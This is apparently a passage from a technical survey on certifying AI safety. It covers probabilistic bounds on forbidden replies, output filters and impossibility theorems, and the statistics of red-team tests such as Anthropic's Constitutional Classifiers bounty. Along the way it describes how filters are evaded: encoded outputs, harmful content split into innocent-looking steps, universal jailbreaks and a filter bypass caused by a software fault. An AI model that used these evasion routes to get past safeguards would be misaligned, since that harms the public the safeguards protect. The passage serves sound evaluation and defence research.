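Wadhwa and colleagues compared the methods on two models with 50 prompts per task, using their own implementation of the rival algorithm. On toxicity, the rival algorithm certified 6 prompts as risky for one model and 20 for the other, against 8 and 47 for BEAVER. On code, it certified 12 and 13, against 19 and 18. The rival algorithm certified no prompts as safe. The comparison favours BEAVER somewhat, because a prompt counted as risky only if violations made up more than 10 percent of the probability, and violations that common are best sought among the most probable replies.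 A harmful reply with a probability of $4 \times 10^{-7}$ is far below BEAVER's tolerance and would stay in the unresolved part of the probability. An evaluator worried about such rare replies would do better with a search designed to find them.

### Changes that would void a certificate

A BEAVER certificate applies to one exact prompt. Rewording the prompt changes the model's output probabilities, and the original bounds do not cover the new ones. The ACAS Xu result is much stronger in this respect because it covers infinitely many inputs, although they all lie in one small region.

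Sampling settings matter almost as much. Wadhwa and colleagues reran Qwen3-4B on the 300 code prompts with different settings.

| Setting | Risky | Safe | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 103 | 53 | 144 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 98 | 148 | 54 |
| Greedy decoding | 85 | 215 | 0 |

Greedy decoding produces only one reply per prompt, so BEAVER can always determine whether a prompt is safe. A company that serves the model this way could truthfully certify 215 of the prompts as safe. But once the parameters are public, anyone can run the model at a higher temperature, where the certificate doesn't apply.

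Two runs with identical settings disagreed on 3 to 6 of the 300 verdicts because the software serving the model returned slightly different probabilities each time. The floating-point objection therefore also applies to BEAVER, whose soundness proof treats the probabilities as exact. A prompt whose bound is very close to 0.9 can fall above it in one run and below it in another.

The replies in these tests were also short, limited to 16 tokens for privacy and 32 for the other two tasks. A reply that reaches the limit counts as complete, so one that turns toxic at the 33rd token counts as compliant. Longer limits quickly become impractical. If every token in a model's most probable reply has a probability of 0.95, a 32-token reply has a probability of 0.19, but a 300-token reply has a probability of about 2 in 10 million. With a tolerance of 0.001, BEAVER would stop following the longer reply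 after about 135 tokens, and working instructions for anything dangerous are usually longer than that.

Models that reason before they answer make this worse, since the reasoning can run to thousands of tokens. Wadhwa and colleagues sample a chain of reasoning and then verify only the short answer after it. With one such model, 7 of 10 toxicity prompts were risky after some chains and safe after others, so the certificate depends on which chain they sampled.

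Finally, every bound is relative to an oracle. No program can decide in general whether code is secure, so the oracle has to check for a list of known bad patterns instead. The privacy oracle recognises 3,294 addresses and would pass a reply that leaked somebody's phone number. In an earlier experiment on toxicity, raising the classifier's threshold from 0.4 to 0.8 cut the number of risky prompts for Llama-3.1-8B from 243 to 201 out of 318, with no change to the model. Nazeri and colleagues used lists of forbidden words in several experiments. One list flagged a reply which warned that hacking is illegal and then named a general-purpose networking package. The same list would pass detailed hacking instructions that avoided its three words, and a bound computed from it would still be sound.

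## Output filters and the limits of a perfect block

BEAVER bounds the chance of a forbidden reply but does not prevent one. A developer who controls the software around a model can go further by restricting what the model can write or by inspecting each finished reply. Restricting what it can write gives a guarantee, but only about the form of the reply.

### Constrained decoding

Many companies use language models to fill in records that another program then reads. The records have to follow a fixed format, often JSON, a standard text format for data. Constrained decoding enforces the format while the model writes. At each step, the software works out which tokens could still lead to a valid record, and it sets the logits of all the others to minus infinity, as *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025) describes. Softmax then gives those tokens a probability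 of exactly zero. If $A$ is the set of allowed tokens and $p(v)$ is the model's ordinary probability for token $v$, the new probability, in the form that *GrammarRL* (2026) gives, is

$$q(v) = \frac{p(v)}{\sum_{u \in A} p(u)} \ \text{ if } v \in A, \qquad q(v) = 0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

Suppose a restaurant's ordering assistant may return only `{"status": "accepted"}` or `{"status": "rejected"}`. A customer writes that they are allergic to peanuts and orders satay noodles. The two permitted outputs differ only in the word after the colon. For that word, the model gives "accepted" a probability of 0.50, "rejected" 0.20, and all other tokens together 0.30 (invented figures, treating each word as one token). The software blocks the other tokens and divides the two remaining probabilities by 0.70, so the assistant accepts the order with probability 0.71 and rejects it with probability 0.29.

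No prompt can make this assistant insult the customer or write chemistry instructions at any temperature. But it will probably sell peanuts to somebody with an allergy, and in this example the constraint has made that more likely.

Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, tested four open models on 300 restaurant orders, including this one. With the provider's strict JSON mode on, every reply had a valid format. The strongest model, GPT-OSS 120B, got 81.3 percent of the orders exactly right and accepted none that it should have refused or queried. Gemma-2-2B got 2 percent right and wrongly accepted an unsafe or unavailable order in 41.7 percent of cases, including the satay noodles. Strict mode didn't increase wrong acceptances for any model, and it reduced them somewhat for the two smallest, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Li's menu had only seven items, so the rates are weak evidence about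 real restaurants. Other tests have had similar results. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), models that already wrote valid function calls chose the right call exactly as often with the constraint as without it.

Even the guarantee about form depends on the software that enforces it. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested four open-source engines on the official test suite for JSON Schema, the language developers use to describe such formats. The suite covers 45 categories of rule and lists records that an engine should allow or block. XGrammar let through at least one invalid record in 38 categories, while Guidance did so in only one. OpenAI's engine accepted only 9 percent of a set of large formats taken from GitHub, but its output complied with every format it accepted. The engines may have improved since these results from early 2025, but a complete claim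 should still name the engine and its version. It should also say that it doesn't cover replies cut off by the length limit, which may be incomplete records, or anyone who can run the model without the engine.

Constrained decoding can ensure that a free-text field contains text, but not that the text is harmless. For that, the developer needs a guard, a program that inspects an output and either passes or blocks it.

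### When a perfect guard exists

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves exactly when a guard can avoid both kinds of error, assuming the model could produce any text. It uses the following terms.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Generator | A program that takes a prompt $u$ and a random seed $r$, always finishes, and returns a finite string $G(u, r)$ |
| Full | Every finite string is the generator's output for some prompt and seed |
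| Policy | The forbidden set $B$, as a fixed set of strings |
| Guard | A program that takes a prompt and an output, always finishes, and either blocks or passes the output |
| Sound | The guard blocks every forbidden output |
| Permissive | The guard passes every permitted output |
| Exact | The guard is both sound and permissive |
| Decidable | Some program always finishes and correctly determines, for any string, whether it belongs to $B$ |

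A guard can be sound by blocking everything or permissive by passing everything, but an exact guard must be both. The theorem states that for a full generator, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that a computer program can determine for every output whether the policy allows it.

One half of the proof is simple. If a program can decide whether a string is forbidden, a guard can run that program and block every forbidden string.

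For the other half, suppose we have an exact guard and want to decide whether a string $w$ is forbidden. The guard's verdict is reliable only for outputs that the generator can produce on the given prompt, so we first need a prompt that can lead to $w$. To find one, we run the generator on all pairs of prompts and seeds in a fixed order until it returns $w$. This search always ends because the generator is full. We then give the guard that prompt together with $w$, and it blocks $w$ if and only if $w$ is forbidden. This works for every string, so the policy is decidable.

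Every guard therefore makes infinitely many errors under an undecidable policy. If a guard made only 50, someone could add a list of those 50 strings to the procedure above and reverse its verdict on each. The corrected procedure would decide the policy, which is impossible. The same argument rules out any other finite number, even if nobody knows which strings belong on the list. A sound guard never passes a forbidden string, so it must block infinitely many permitted ones.

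A list of banned phrases is a decidable policy, since a program can search for them. A policy against programs that would ever delete the user's files is undecidable. Given any program Q, we can write a second program that runs Q in isolation and then deletes the files if Q finishes. The second program is forbidden exactly when Q finishes, so a guard that enforced the policy exactly could be used to determine whether any given program finishes. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can solve it. Rice's theorem extends this result to every policy that depends only on what programs do, unless it forbids all programs or none. Adding a time limit makes the file policy decidable, because a guard can run a program for, say, a million steps and check whether it deletes anything. Amer and colleagues prove a corresponding theorem for monitors, which check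 a program's actions as it runs.

The paper is the first version of a preprint. Amer and colleagues present its results as consequences of the halting problem, Rice's theorem and Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, and they credit Kevin Hamlen, Greg Morrisett and Fred Schneider with the corresponding 2006 result for program analysis. The main proof is a few lines long and easy to check, so the more important question is how well its assumptions fit real chatbots.

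### Length limits, averages and attackers

Unlike a full generator, a chatbot with a length limit can produce only finitely many strings. Any policy over those strings is decidable, because a program can store the correct verdict for each one in a table. An exact guard therefore exists in principle for every real chatbot. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and replies of 300 tokens, the table would need $10^{1500}$ entries, and somebody would have to know the right verdict for each one. A cleverer guard might not need a table, but Amer and colleagues show that for an undecidable policy, no algorithm can take a length limit and return a correct guard for that limit. Such an algorithm would make the policy decidable, because anybody could classify a string by generating the guard for its length and running it.

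None of this proves that a good guard for a particular chatbot is impossible or would need a lot of computation. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) address computation more directly in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some models and some definitions of harm, no efficient filter can tell harmful outputs from harmless ones.

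The theorem also sets no minimum for a guard's average error rate, since the infinitely many errors may all fall on strings that almost never occur. Suppose 10,000 different replies account for 99.9 percent of what an assistant writes. A guard that passes the permitted replies among those 10,000 and blocks everything else is sound, and it blocks a permitted reply at most once in 1,000 replies. Such a finite list exists for any assistant and any error rate above zero, although for a general chatbot it would be impossibly long.

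A low average error rate is not enough if some users are trying to get past the guard. Suppose one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, and a fifth of those requests succeed. Then one request in 50,000 produces a forbidden reply, even if the guard never fails on other requests. That is already twice the rate the developer in the nerve-agent example tolerated. For a policy defined by meaning or effect, Amer and colleagues recommend stating a tolerated error rate, the expected use and the attacker, which are also parts of a complete inability claim.

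They also show that, for a full generator and an infinite forbidden set, no program can read an arbitrary guard's code and determine whether the guard is sound. This holds even if the policy is a single banned phrase. For any program Q, somebody can write a guard that passes a string exactly when Q finishes within as many steps as the string has characters. If Q never finishes, the guard blocks everything and is sound. If Q does finish, the guard passes every sufficiently long string, including some that contain the banned phrase. A program that could determine whether all such guards are sound would therefore solve the halting problem. An inspector can still prove that particular guards are sound.

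Amer and colleagues also object to treating a wrongly blocked reply as a harmless mistake, because it might have contained a warning or a remedy that somebody needed. They acknowledge that their theorem doesn't show that this happens, since it only counts strings and the wrongly blocked ones may all be worthless. The objection still applies to a developer who reports only what a filter caught, because a buyer needs to know both how often the filter misses prohibited outputs and how often it blocks acceptable ones.

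### Harm that depends on the recipient

The theorem and the exception for limited lengths both treat the forbidden set as a fixed set of strings. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue that the harm in a reply also depends on what the recipient can do with it. Giving someone an encoded version of a harmful text is just as harmful as giving them the original if they can decode it.

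This leads to an impossibility result for replies of limited length. Suppose that the model can apply any encoding a user describes, and that the filter's operator doesn't know which encodings the user can reverse. For any harmless-looking reply and any forbidden text of limited length, some encoding turns the text into exactly that reply, so the reply might be the forbidden text in disguise. An operator who insists on blocking every possible disguise must therefore block every reply. This doesn't contradict the existence of an exact guard for limited lengths, because the forbidden set now depends on which encodings the recipient can reverse.

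Taken literally, the argument overstates what attackers can do. Only someone who already had a nerve-agent recipe could design an encoding that turned it into an ordinary weather report. Glukhov and colleagues accept that real attackers would have to use general-purpose encodings, which don't depend on knowing the output in advance. These often produce text that no ordinary request would call for, and a developer can choose to block text that the filter cannot interpret. Glukhov and colleagues also note that the models of 2023 often made mistakes when transforming text, a limitation that matters less as models improve and gain access to other software.

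Combining outputs is harder to rule out. A user may combine several permitted replies into something forbidden. Glukhov and colleagues compare this to a plot described by Isaac Asimov, in which several robots each carry out a step that looks innocent and together poison a human. A filter that inspects one reply at a time would not block any of the steps. The user must know which parts to ask for and how they fit together. In the extreme case, where the parts are single letters, the user would already have to know the whole forbidden text to assemble it.

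In the nerve-agent example, two chemists read each reply on its own. They could pass 20 replies that together amount to working instructions, and the developer would record no failures. To catch this, the developer would have to define the forbidden set over everything one person receives, which means linking that person's conversations and perhaps several accounts. Glukhov and colleagues therefore want developers to treat filtering as a computer security problem, controlling who has access and monitoring what they do. A developer could also allow only replies from an approved list, but this would make the model much less useful. Even then, each choice between replies conveys a little information, which could in theory add up over many requests.

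The analysis leaves out filters that read the model's internal activations. The result about encodings also doesn't strictly apply to a filter that examines the prompt and the reply together, since the prompt may reveal the encoding.

### Formal guarantees for guard classifiers

A filter that judges meaning is usually a classifier, a neural network trained on examples of harmful and harmless text. Developers mostly support their claims about such filters with attempts to get past them, which can rule out only the attacks that somebody tried. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) instead tried to prove that a classifier catches every input in a region.

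Kezins and colleagues studied classifiers that work in two stages. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, turns a text into a list of $d$ numbers, $x$. A final layer then computes $z = w \cdot x + b$ and converts it into a score between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. The classifier flags the text if the score is above a threshold $\tau$. The researchers analyzed only the final layer because proving anything useful about the whole transformer is too hard.

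They ran 10,000 harmful texts from ToxiGen, a machine-generated collection of hate speech, through each classifier and recorded the resulting lists of numbers. They then treated each list as a point in $d$-dimensional space and drew a box around the points. The box is certified if every point inside it, including points that match none of the 10,000 texts, scores above the threshold. This is easy to check. Each coordinate contributes separately to $z$, so the lowest value lies at a corner of the box. If coordinate $i$ runs from $l_i$ to $u_i$, that value is

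$$z_{\min} = b + \sum_{i:\, w_i \ge 0} w_i l_i + \sum_{i:\, w_i < 0} w_i u_i,$$

and the box is certified if $\sigma(z_{\min}) > \tau$.

For example, let $d = 2$, $w = (2, -1)$, $b = 0$ and $\tau = 0.5$. Suppose two harmful texts lie at (1, 0) and (3, 4). Both have $z = 2$ and score 0.88, so the classifier flags them. The box around them also contains the corner (1, 4), where $z = -2$ and the score is 0.12. The box fails, although the classifier flags both texts and there may be no text at that corner. Kezins and colleagues rotate their boxes to follow the data, which would solve the problem for two points. With thousands of points in hundreds of dimensions or more, rotation only reduces the empty space.

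They trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and tested each at two thresholds. One threshold balances missed harmful texts against false alarms. The other, which is more cautious, is the lowest score that any harmful text received in a test set of 100. They also tried dividing the points into clusters and putting a box around each. No configuration passed for any classifier at either threshold.

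As an alternative to boxes, they fitted a Gaussian mixture (a combination of bell-shaped distributions) to the harmful points and calculated how much of the mixture's probability lies above the threshold.

| Classifier | Thresholds (balanced, cautious) | Lowest score among the 10,000 harmful texts | Boxes | Share of the mixture above the threshold (balanced, cautious) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48, 0.13 | 0.070 | All fail | 55%, 100% |
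| GPT-2 | 0.37, 0.15 | 0.002 | All fail | 90%, 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.003 | All fail | 80%, 80% |

The lowest scores explain much of the result. The single box contains all 10,000 points, and for every classifier at least one of those points was already below both thresholds, so the box was bound to fail. Running the classifier on the 10,000 texts would have shown this. Kezins and colleagues cite the low scores as evidence that the failures are real and not due to empty space in the boxes. This is reasonable, but the evidence comes from an ordinary test. Some of the misses are also debatable. In one published example, the prompt is a list of sexist remarks and the reply is an unrelated comment about local news articles, so whether the classifier was wrong depends on whether it should judge the prompt or the reply.

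The percentages are for the fitted mixture, not for real texts. BERT gets 100 percent at the cautious threshold of 0.13, even though one of the texts used to fit the mixture scored 0.070 and would have got through.

The regions also represent harmful text poorly. Kezins and colleagues built boxes from 9,900 of the harmful texts and tested them on 100 other harmful texts and 100 harmless ones. The single box for GPT-2 contained 83 percent of the harmful texts but also a large share of the harmless ones, which a good classifier should let through. For Llama-3.1-8B, by far the most accurate of the three in ordinary testing, the box contained only 23 percent of the harmful texts. Even if that box had passed verification, the certificate would not have covered the other 77 percent, and it would have been even less likely to cover instructions for weapons, because every text used to build the box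 was hate speech. And since the proof leaves out the transformer, checking whether a new prompt is covered requires running the classifier on it, and the resulting score already shows whether the classifier flags it.

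## Red-team tests that find no failure: Constitutional Classifiers

Nobody can yet prove that a filter blocks every harmful reply, so developers pay people to try to get past it. This is called red-teaming, and when testers try hard and fail, developers often cite the result as evidence of safety. An unusually well-documented case is Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters that the AI company Anthropic built around its Claude models to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic has published the effort spent and the failures found for several versions, so outsiders can work out how much evidence of safety each test without a failure provides.

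### The claim and the 2025 bounty

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version. One classifier reads the user's prompt. A second reads the model's reply as it is written and stops it if the classifier's score passes a threshold. Both are language models that Anthropic trained further on machine-written examples based on a "constitution", a plain-language description of permitted and forbidden content. The constitution for chemical weapons, for instance, permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals.

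Sharma and colleagues claimed that their testers had found no universal jailbreak, which they define as a prompting strategy that reliably gets detailed harmful answers to the vast majority of questions in a domain. They did not claim that the system never gives a harmful answer. They reason that a trick that works on only a few questions is of little use, because making a weapon takes many steps and a non-expert cannot check the answers. In a simple model, they give an attacker a 60 percent chance of a detailed answer at each step, based on their most successful tester. If success at each step is independent of success at the others, the chance of getting detailed answers for all steps of a ten-step process is $0.6^{10}$, or 0.6 percent. A universal jailbreak is dangerous because it breaks this independence and gets the attacker an answer at nearly every step.

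Anthropic ran the test through HackerOne, a company that organises rewards for finding security faults. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 took an active part. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for each report of a jailbreak and paid out $95,000 in all. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs and participants' own reports that the testers spent 4,720 hours, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000 hours" in their summary reflects the low end of that range.

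The oracle, a language model, compared each answer with a checklist drawn from the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as much as the unguarded model's. None of the 113 reports contained successful answers to all ten questions, though nine contained more than six. When answers had to match the unguarded model's full detail, no report contained more than five successes, and no tester succeeded on more than six questions even with all their reports combined.

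These figures depend on the questions and the oracle. More than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question and only four on the hardest, so a set of ten easier questions might have produced a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues also think many high-scoring answers were less useful than their scores suggest. They acknowledge that the grader had trouble telling harmless knowledge from usable instructions, so it could have scored answers too high or too low.

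One report at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a software fault that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply, and they did not count it. Excluding it is fair if the claim is about the classifiers, but it counts as a failure if the claim is about the whole system that users interact with.

The tested prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website, which made it impractical as a product. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version against chemical weapons that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. It blocked 95 percent of a set of prepared jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 percent for the model alone. But the bounty's testers never attacked this version, so their failure against the prototype is not evidence about it.

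### The public demonstration and later versions

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a newer version of the classifiers to the public for a week and invited people to try to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 participants, four succeeded on all eight, and Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak. The public test produced this jailbreak within days, although thousands of hours of closed testing on an earlier version had found none.

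*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports on four further systems, each tested with eight questions. The paper calls an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the system to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Model it guards | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty |
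|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production-grade | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The last-generation system has separate classifiers for prompts and replies, like the 2025 design. The exchange classifier reads the reply together with the prompt. The two-stage system screens everything with a classifier that takes little compute and sends only the suspicious tenth to a better one. The production-grade system replaces that first classifier with a small probe that reads the guarded model's internal activations. It flagged only 0.05 percent of requests in a month-long trial on real traffic.

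The zero for the two-stage system covers only the bounty. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert testers outside it did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The result therefore depended on how well equipped the testers were. The zero also counts only jailbreaks that produced answers about as detailed as an unguarded model's, whereas the four universal jailbreaks in the first row had to reach only half that detail.

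The production-grade system has the best record of the four, with no universal jailbreaks and one high-risk vulnerability in about 1,736 hours of testing, but it also received the fewest queries, 198,000. Testers found four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 queries to the last generation. At that rate, they would expect to find 1.1 in 198,000 queries, and they would find none about 32 percent of the time. The high-risk vulnerabilities are only slightly more informative. If the two systems were equally weak, at most one of their 14 combined high-risk vulnerabilities would be in the production-grade system about 15 percent of the time. The bounty counts alone don't establish that the production-grade system is better, but Cunningham and colleagues have other evidence of improvement, including a test on about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges in which a probe and a classifier together let through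 fewer attacks than either did alone.

### What zero failures in n trials shows

The nerve-agent example used an approximate upper limit of $3/n$ on the failure rate after a clean run, meaning $n$ independent trials without a failure. The exact 95 percent limit, $p_U$, is the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance:

$$(1-p_U)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p_U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

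The 3 in the approximation comes from $\ln 0.05 \approx -3.00$. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and doctors have used it since the 1980s for side effects that no patient in a trial has had.

| Clean trials | 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate | Chance that a system failing 1 time in 10,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.99% | 97% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 95% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 74% |
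| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5% |

After 300 trials with no failures, a failure rate of about 1 percent is still possible. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 with 95 percent confidence takes 29,956 clean trials, and a service with that rate would still give an average of 100 forbidden replies per million requests of the tested kind. The 95 percent confidence means that if the true rate were at or above the one ruled out, a clean run would happen at most 5 percent of the time. It is not the probability that the true rate is lower.

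The upper limit from the bounty depends heavily on what counts as a trial. If each of the 183 active participants counts as one trial, and they were a random sample of future attackers, the absence of a universal jailbreak gives an upper limit of 1.6 percent, or about 160 successful attackers in every 10,000. In the public demonstration, one of 339 participants (0.3 percent) found a universal jailbreak. That rate is below the bounty's upper limit, so the two results would be compatible even if the two versions had been equally strong.

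Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, turn this reasoning into a formal test for capabilities. The evaluator chooses a threshold $p_0$ and runs $n$ trials of a dangerous task, of which the model completes $k$. The evaluator may conclude that the model's true rate is below $p_0$ if so few completions would be unlikely at $p_0$ itself:

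$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p_0^{\,i} (1-p_0)^{n-i} \le 0.05.$$

For a threshold of 1 percent, this takes 299 trials with no completions or 473 with one. An evaluator with only 100 trials cannot reach the conclusion, however incapable the model is. Even a model with a true rate of 0.1 percent, a tenth of the threshold, would complete the task at least once in 299 trials about a quarter of the time, and so fail the test that allows no completions. Statisticians call a test underpowered if it is too small to have a good chance of establishing something true. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their test to published results and found that several widely cited evaluations reporting an absent capability are underpowered at the thresholds their policy claims imply.

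A sequential test, which checks the evidence after every trial and stops as soon as there is enough, takes up to 40 percent fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. Testing many capabilities at once requires more trials for each. An evaluator who wants 95 percent confidence that ten capabilities are all absent can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error of 5 percent by ten. At a threshold of 1 percent, each capability then needs 528 clean trials.

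### How far a clean run should change somebody's mind

An upper limit does not tell a regulator how much to revise an earlier opinion. For that, Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the same result is under two rival hypotheses. For a clean run and two possible failure rates, a high one $p_h$ and a low one $p_l$, it is

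$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-p_h}{1-p_l}\right)^n.$$

The new odds in favour of the high rate are the earlier odds multiplied by $\Lambda$. A $\Lambda$ of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a $\Lambda$ near zero almost rules out the high rate.

Kaur's main example uses 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used public collection of harmful requests. For rates of 0.1 percent and 0.05 percent, $\Lambda$ is 0.77. If someone thought the two rates equally likely before the test, 520 refusals in a row should lower the probability they give the higher rate only slightly, from 50 percent to about 44 percent.

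The evidence is weak partly because the two rates are so close. If the alternative to 0.1 percent were a system that never fails, $\Lambda$ would be $0.999^{520}$, or 0.59, which is somewhat stronger evidence. The size of the rates matters far more. With 1 percent against 0.5 percent, the same clean run divides the odds by almost 14. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are adequate for common failures but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. When one rate is twice the other, halving the odds that a system has the higher rate takes 138 clean prompts if that rate is 1 percent, but 13,862 if it is 1 in 10,000.

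How small $\Lambda$ has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who starts with even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times worse than delaying a model unnecessarily. This regulator should require a $\Lambda$ of 0.01 or less, which takes 915 clean prompts for a rate of 1 percent and 92,097 for a rate of 1 in 10,000.

Readers can do these calculations only if developers publish the counts. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about frontier models, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers of both failures and trials for a yes-or-no measure of harm. That result, in Anthropic's report on Claude 2, was that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal for 4 of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five replies to each prompt, 1,640 in total, but the report gives the number of prompts that led to a harmful reply,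 not the number of harmful replies. A reader can calculate that between 0.33 and 3.09 percent of such prompts can lead to a harmful reply, but not how often a user would get one.

### Attackers and the assumption of random trials

All of these formulas assume independent trials drawn from the same population as future use. Collections of test prompts already tend to violate independence, because people tend to write many variants of a few ideas. If a model refuses one variant, it will probably refuse the others. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of prompts by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of variants per idea and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results. If 300 prompts consist of 12 ideas with 25 variants each and a correlation of 0.1, they are equivalent to about 88 independent prompts, and the upper limit on the failure rate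 rises from 1 percent to about 3.3 percent. Kaur warns that the correction is only approximate, but any positive correlation makes a test with no failures less informative.

Human attackers depart further from the independence assumption, because they learn from each refusal. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the response to the last, has made one trial in Kaur's sense, not 100. For a second trial, a different person would have to start again without the first expert's notes. On this view, the number of independent trials in the production-grade test is much closer to the number of testers than to the 198,000 queries.

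One such campaign can nevertheless provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. Suppose a team of testers would beat 90 percent of weak systems and 10 percent of strong ones. If the team fails, the odds that the system is weak fall ninefold. Kaur calculates that this is about as much evidence as 4,400 prompts without a failure provide for a failure rate of 0.05 percent over one of 0.1 percent. But if the team would also beat 85 percent of strong systems, its failure reduces the odds by only a third. To interpret a team's failure, the developer therefore has to know how often the team succeeds against strong systems as well as weak ones.

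Kaur recommends measuring the first of these rates with a positive control, a system that the evaluator already knows to be weak. Anthropic's results include an informal one. Testers in the same programme found four universal jailbreaks in the last-generation system, after 27 hours each on average by their own reports, so a later failure to find any is not simply a sign of incompetent testers. The evidence would be stronger if the same people had attacked both systems for the same time, under the same rules and with the same questions.

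Even a perfectly independent sample of prompts cannot show how well a filter will stop attackers unless something links the sampled prompts to the ones attackers use. Suppose that one prompt in ten billion gets past the filter. A random test will almost certainly miss it, but once an attacker publishes it, the failure rate is close to 100 percent for everyone who copies it. Kaur compared two public collections of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user requests and found that the collections' prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real requests. But the real requests were mostly ordinary, so the comparison does not show how far the collections are from real attacks, of which Kaur knows of no large public record.

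Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves a more general limit for adversaries who wait. Suppose an evaluator certifies a system, never inspects it again and cannot withdraw the certificate, and an adversary interferes with the system only after certification. Until then, the evaluator's observations have the same probabilities as they would without an adversary, so the evaluator cannot distinguish the two cases with any test.

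Singh also calculates the damage. Let the certificate permit $H$ further uses, let the harmful event have probability $v$ per use under attack and $p_c$ otherwise, and let the evaluator certify a system that nobody is attacking with probability at least $1-\gamma$. The expected number of extra harmful events is then at least

$$H\,(v - p_c)\,(1-\gamma).$$

With invented figures of 10,000 uses, probabilities of 5 percent and 0.1 percent, and a 95 percent chance of certification, this comes to about 466. A stricter test helps only if it also certifies fewer honest systems. Singh compares the problem to cars whose software kept emissions low during tests but not on the road.

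The theorem shows that such an adversary is possible but not that one is likely, and its conditions only partly fit a chatbot because Anthropic can monitor its traffic and retrain its classifiers at any time. Singh shows that an evaluator can limit harmful events if it keeps monitoring, sees every such event and can permanently switch the system off. The number of harmful events above a chosen reference rate can then be held to roughly the square root of the number of uses. This bound does not help if the first event is a catastrophe. A bounty has a similar weakness, since a participant who found a universal jailbreak could have kept it for later. The reward makes that less attractive, but Anthropic still cannot tell a tester who found nothing from one who stayed silent.

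### What coverage of a prompt space could mean

Developers sometimes say a red-team exercise has good coverage. When the set of possible inputs is small, coverage is the share of them that testers have tried. There are so many possible prompts that this share is always practically zero, so coverage has to be defined another way.

One candidate comes from ecology, where researchers ask whether they have overlooked a species that is reasonably common. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, study the most common category that has not yet appeared in a sample. They write about species, mutations and the like, but the mathematics could also apply to families of attack. A tester would record which families appear in each of $n$ independent sessions. If there are $M$ possible families in total,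 then with confidence $1-\alpha$ no unseen family appears in more than about

$$\frac{\ln(M/\alpha)}{n}$$

of sessions. With $M = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, this is the rule of three. With 1,000 families and 300 sessions the limit is 3.3 percent, and it takes about 9,900 sessions to bring it down to 0.1 percent. The developer could then say that the exercise has probably covered every family of attack that at least one session in 1,000 would contain.

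The formula requires the number of families, which nobody knows for jailbreaks. Colombi and colleagues prove that if this number is unlimited, no useful limit fixed in advance holds in every case. However, they give limits that depend on the data, under a mild condition on how common the families are, so coverage can still be meaningful when the number of families is unlimited.

More seriously, the limit concerns only how often testers try something. It does not show that the filter stops every attack in the families they tried, since a family may contain both weak and strong examples. It also does not cover attacks that none of the testers would think of. Even an exercise that covered everything this year's testers would try would miss a technique invented next year.

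### Forecasting rare failures from a small sample

A pass-or-fail test does not show how close a model came to failing. Two prompts may both produce a refusal even if the chance of a forbidden reply was one in a million for the first and one in a trillion for the second. Jones, Tong and colleagues use these probabilities to predict failures at a scale nobody has tested (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025).

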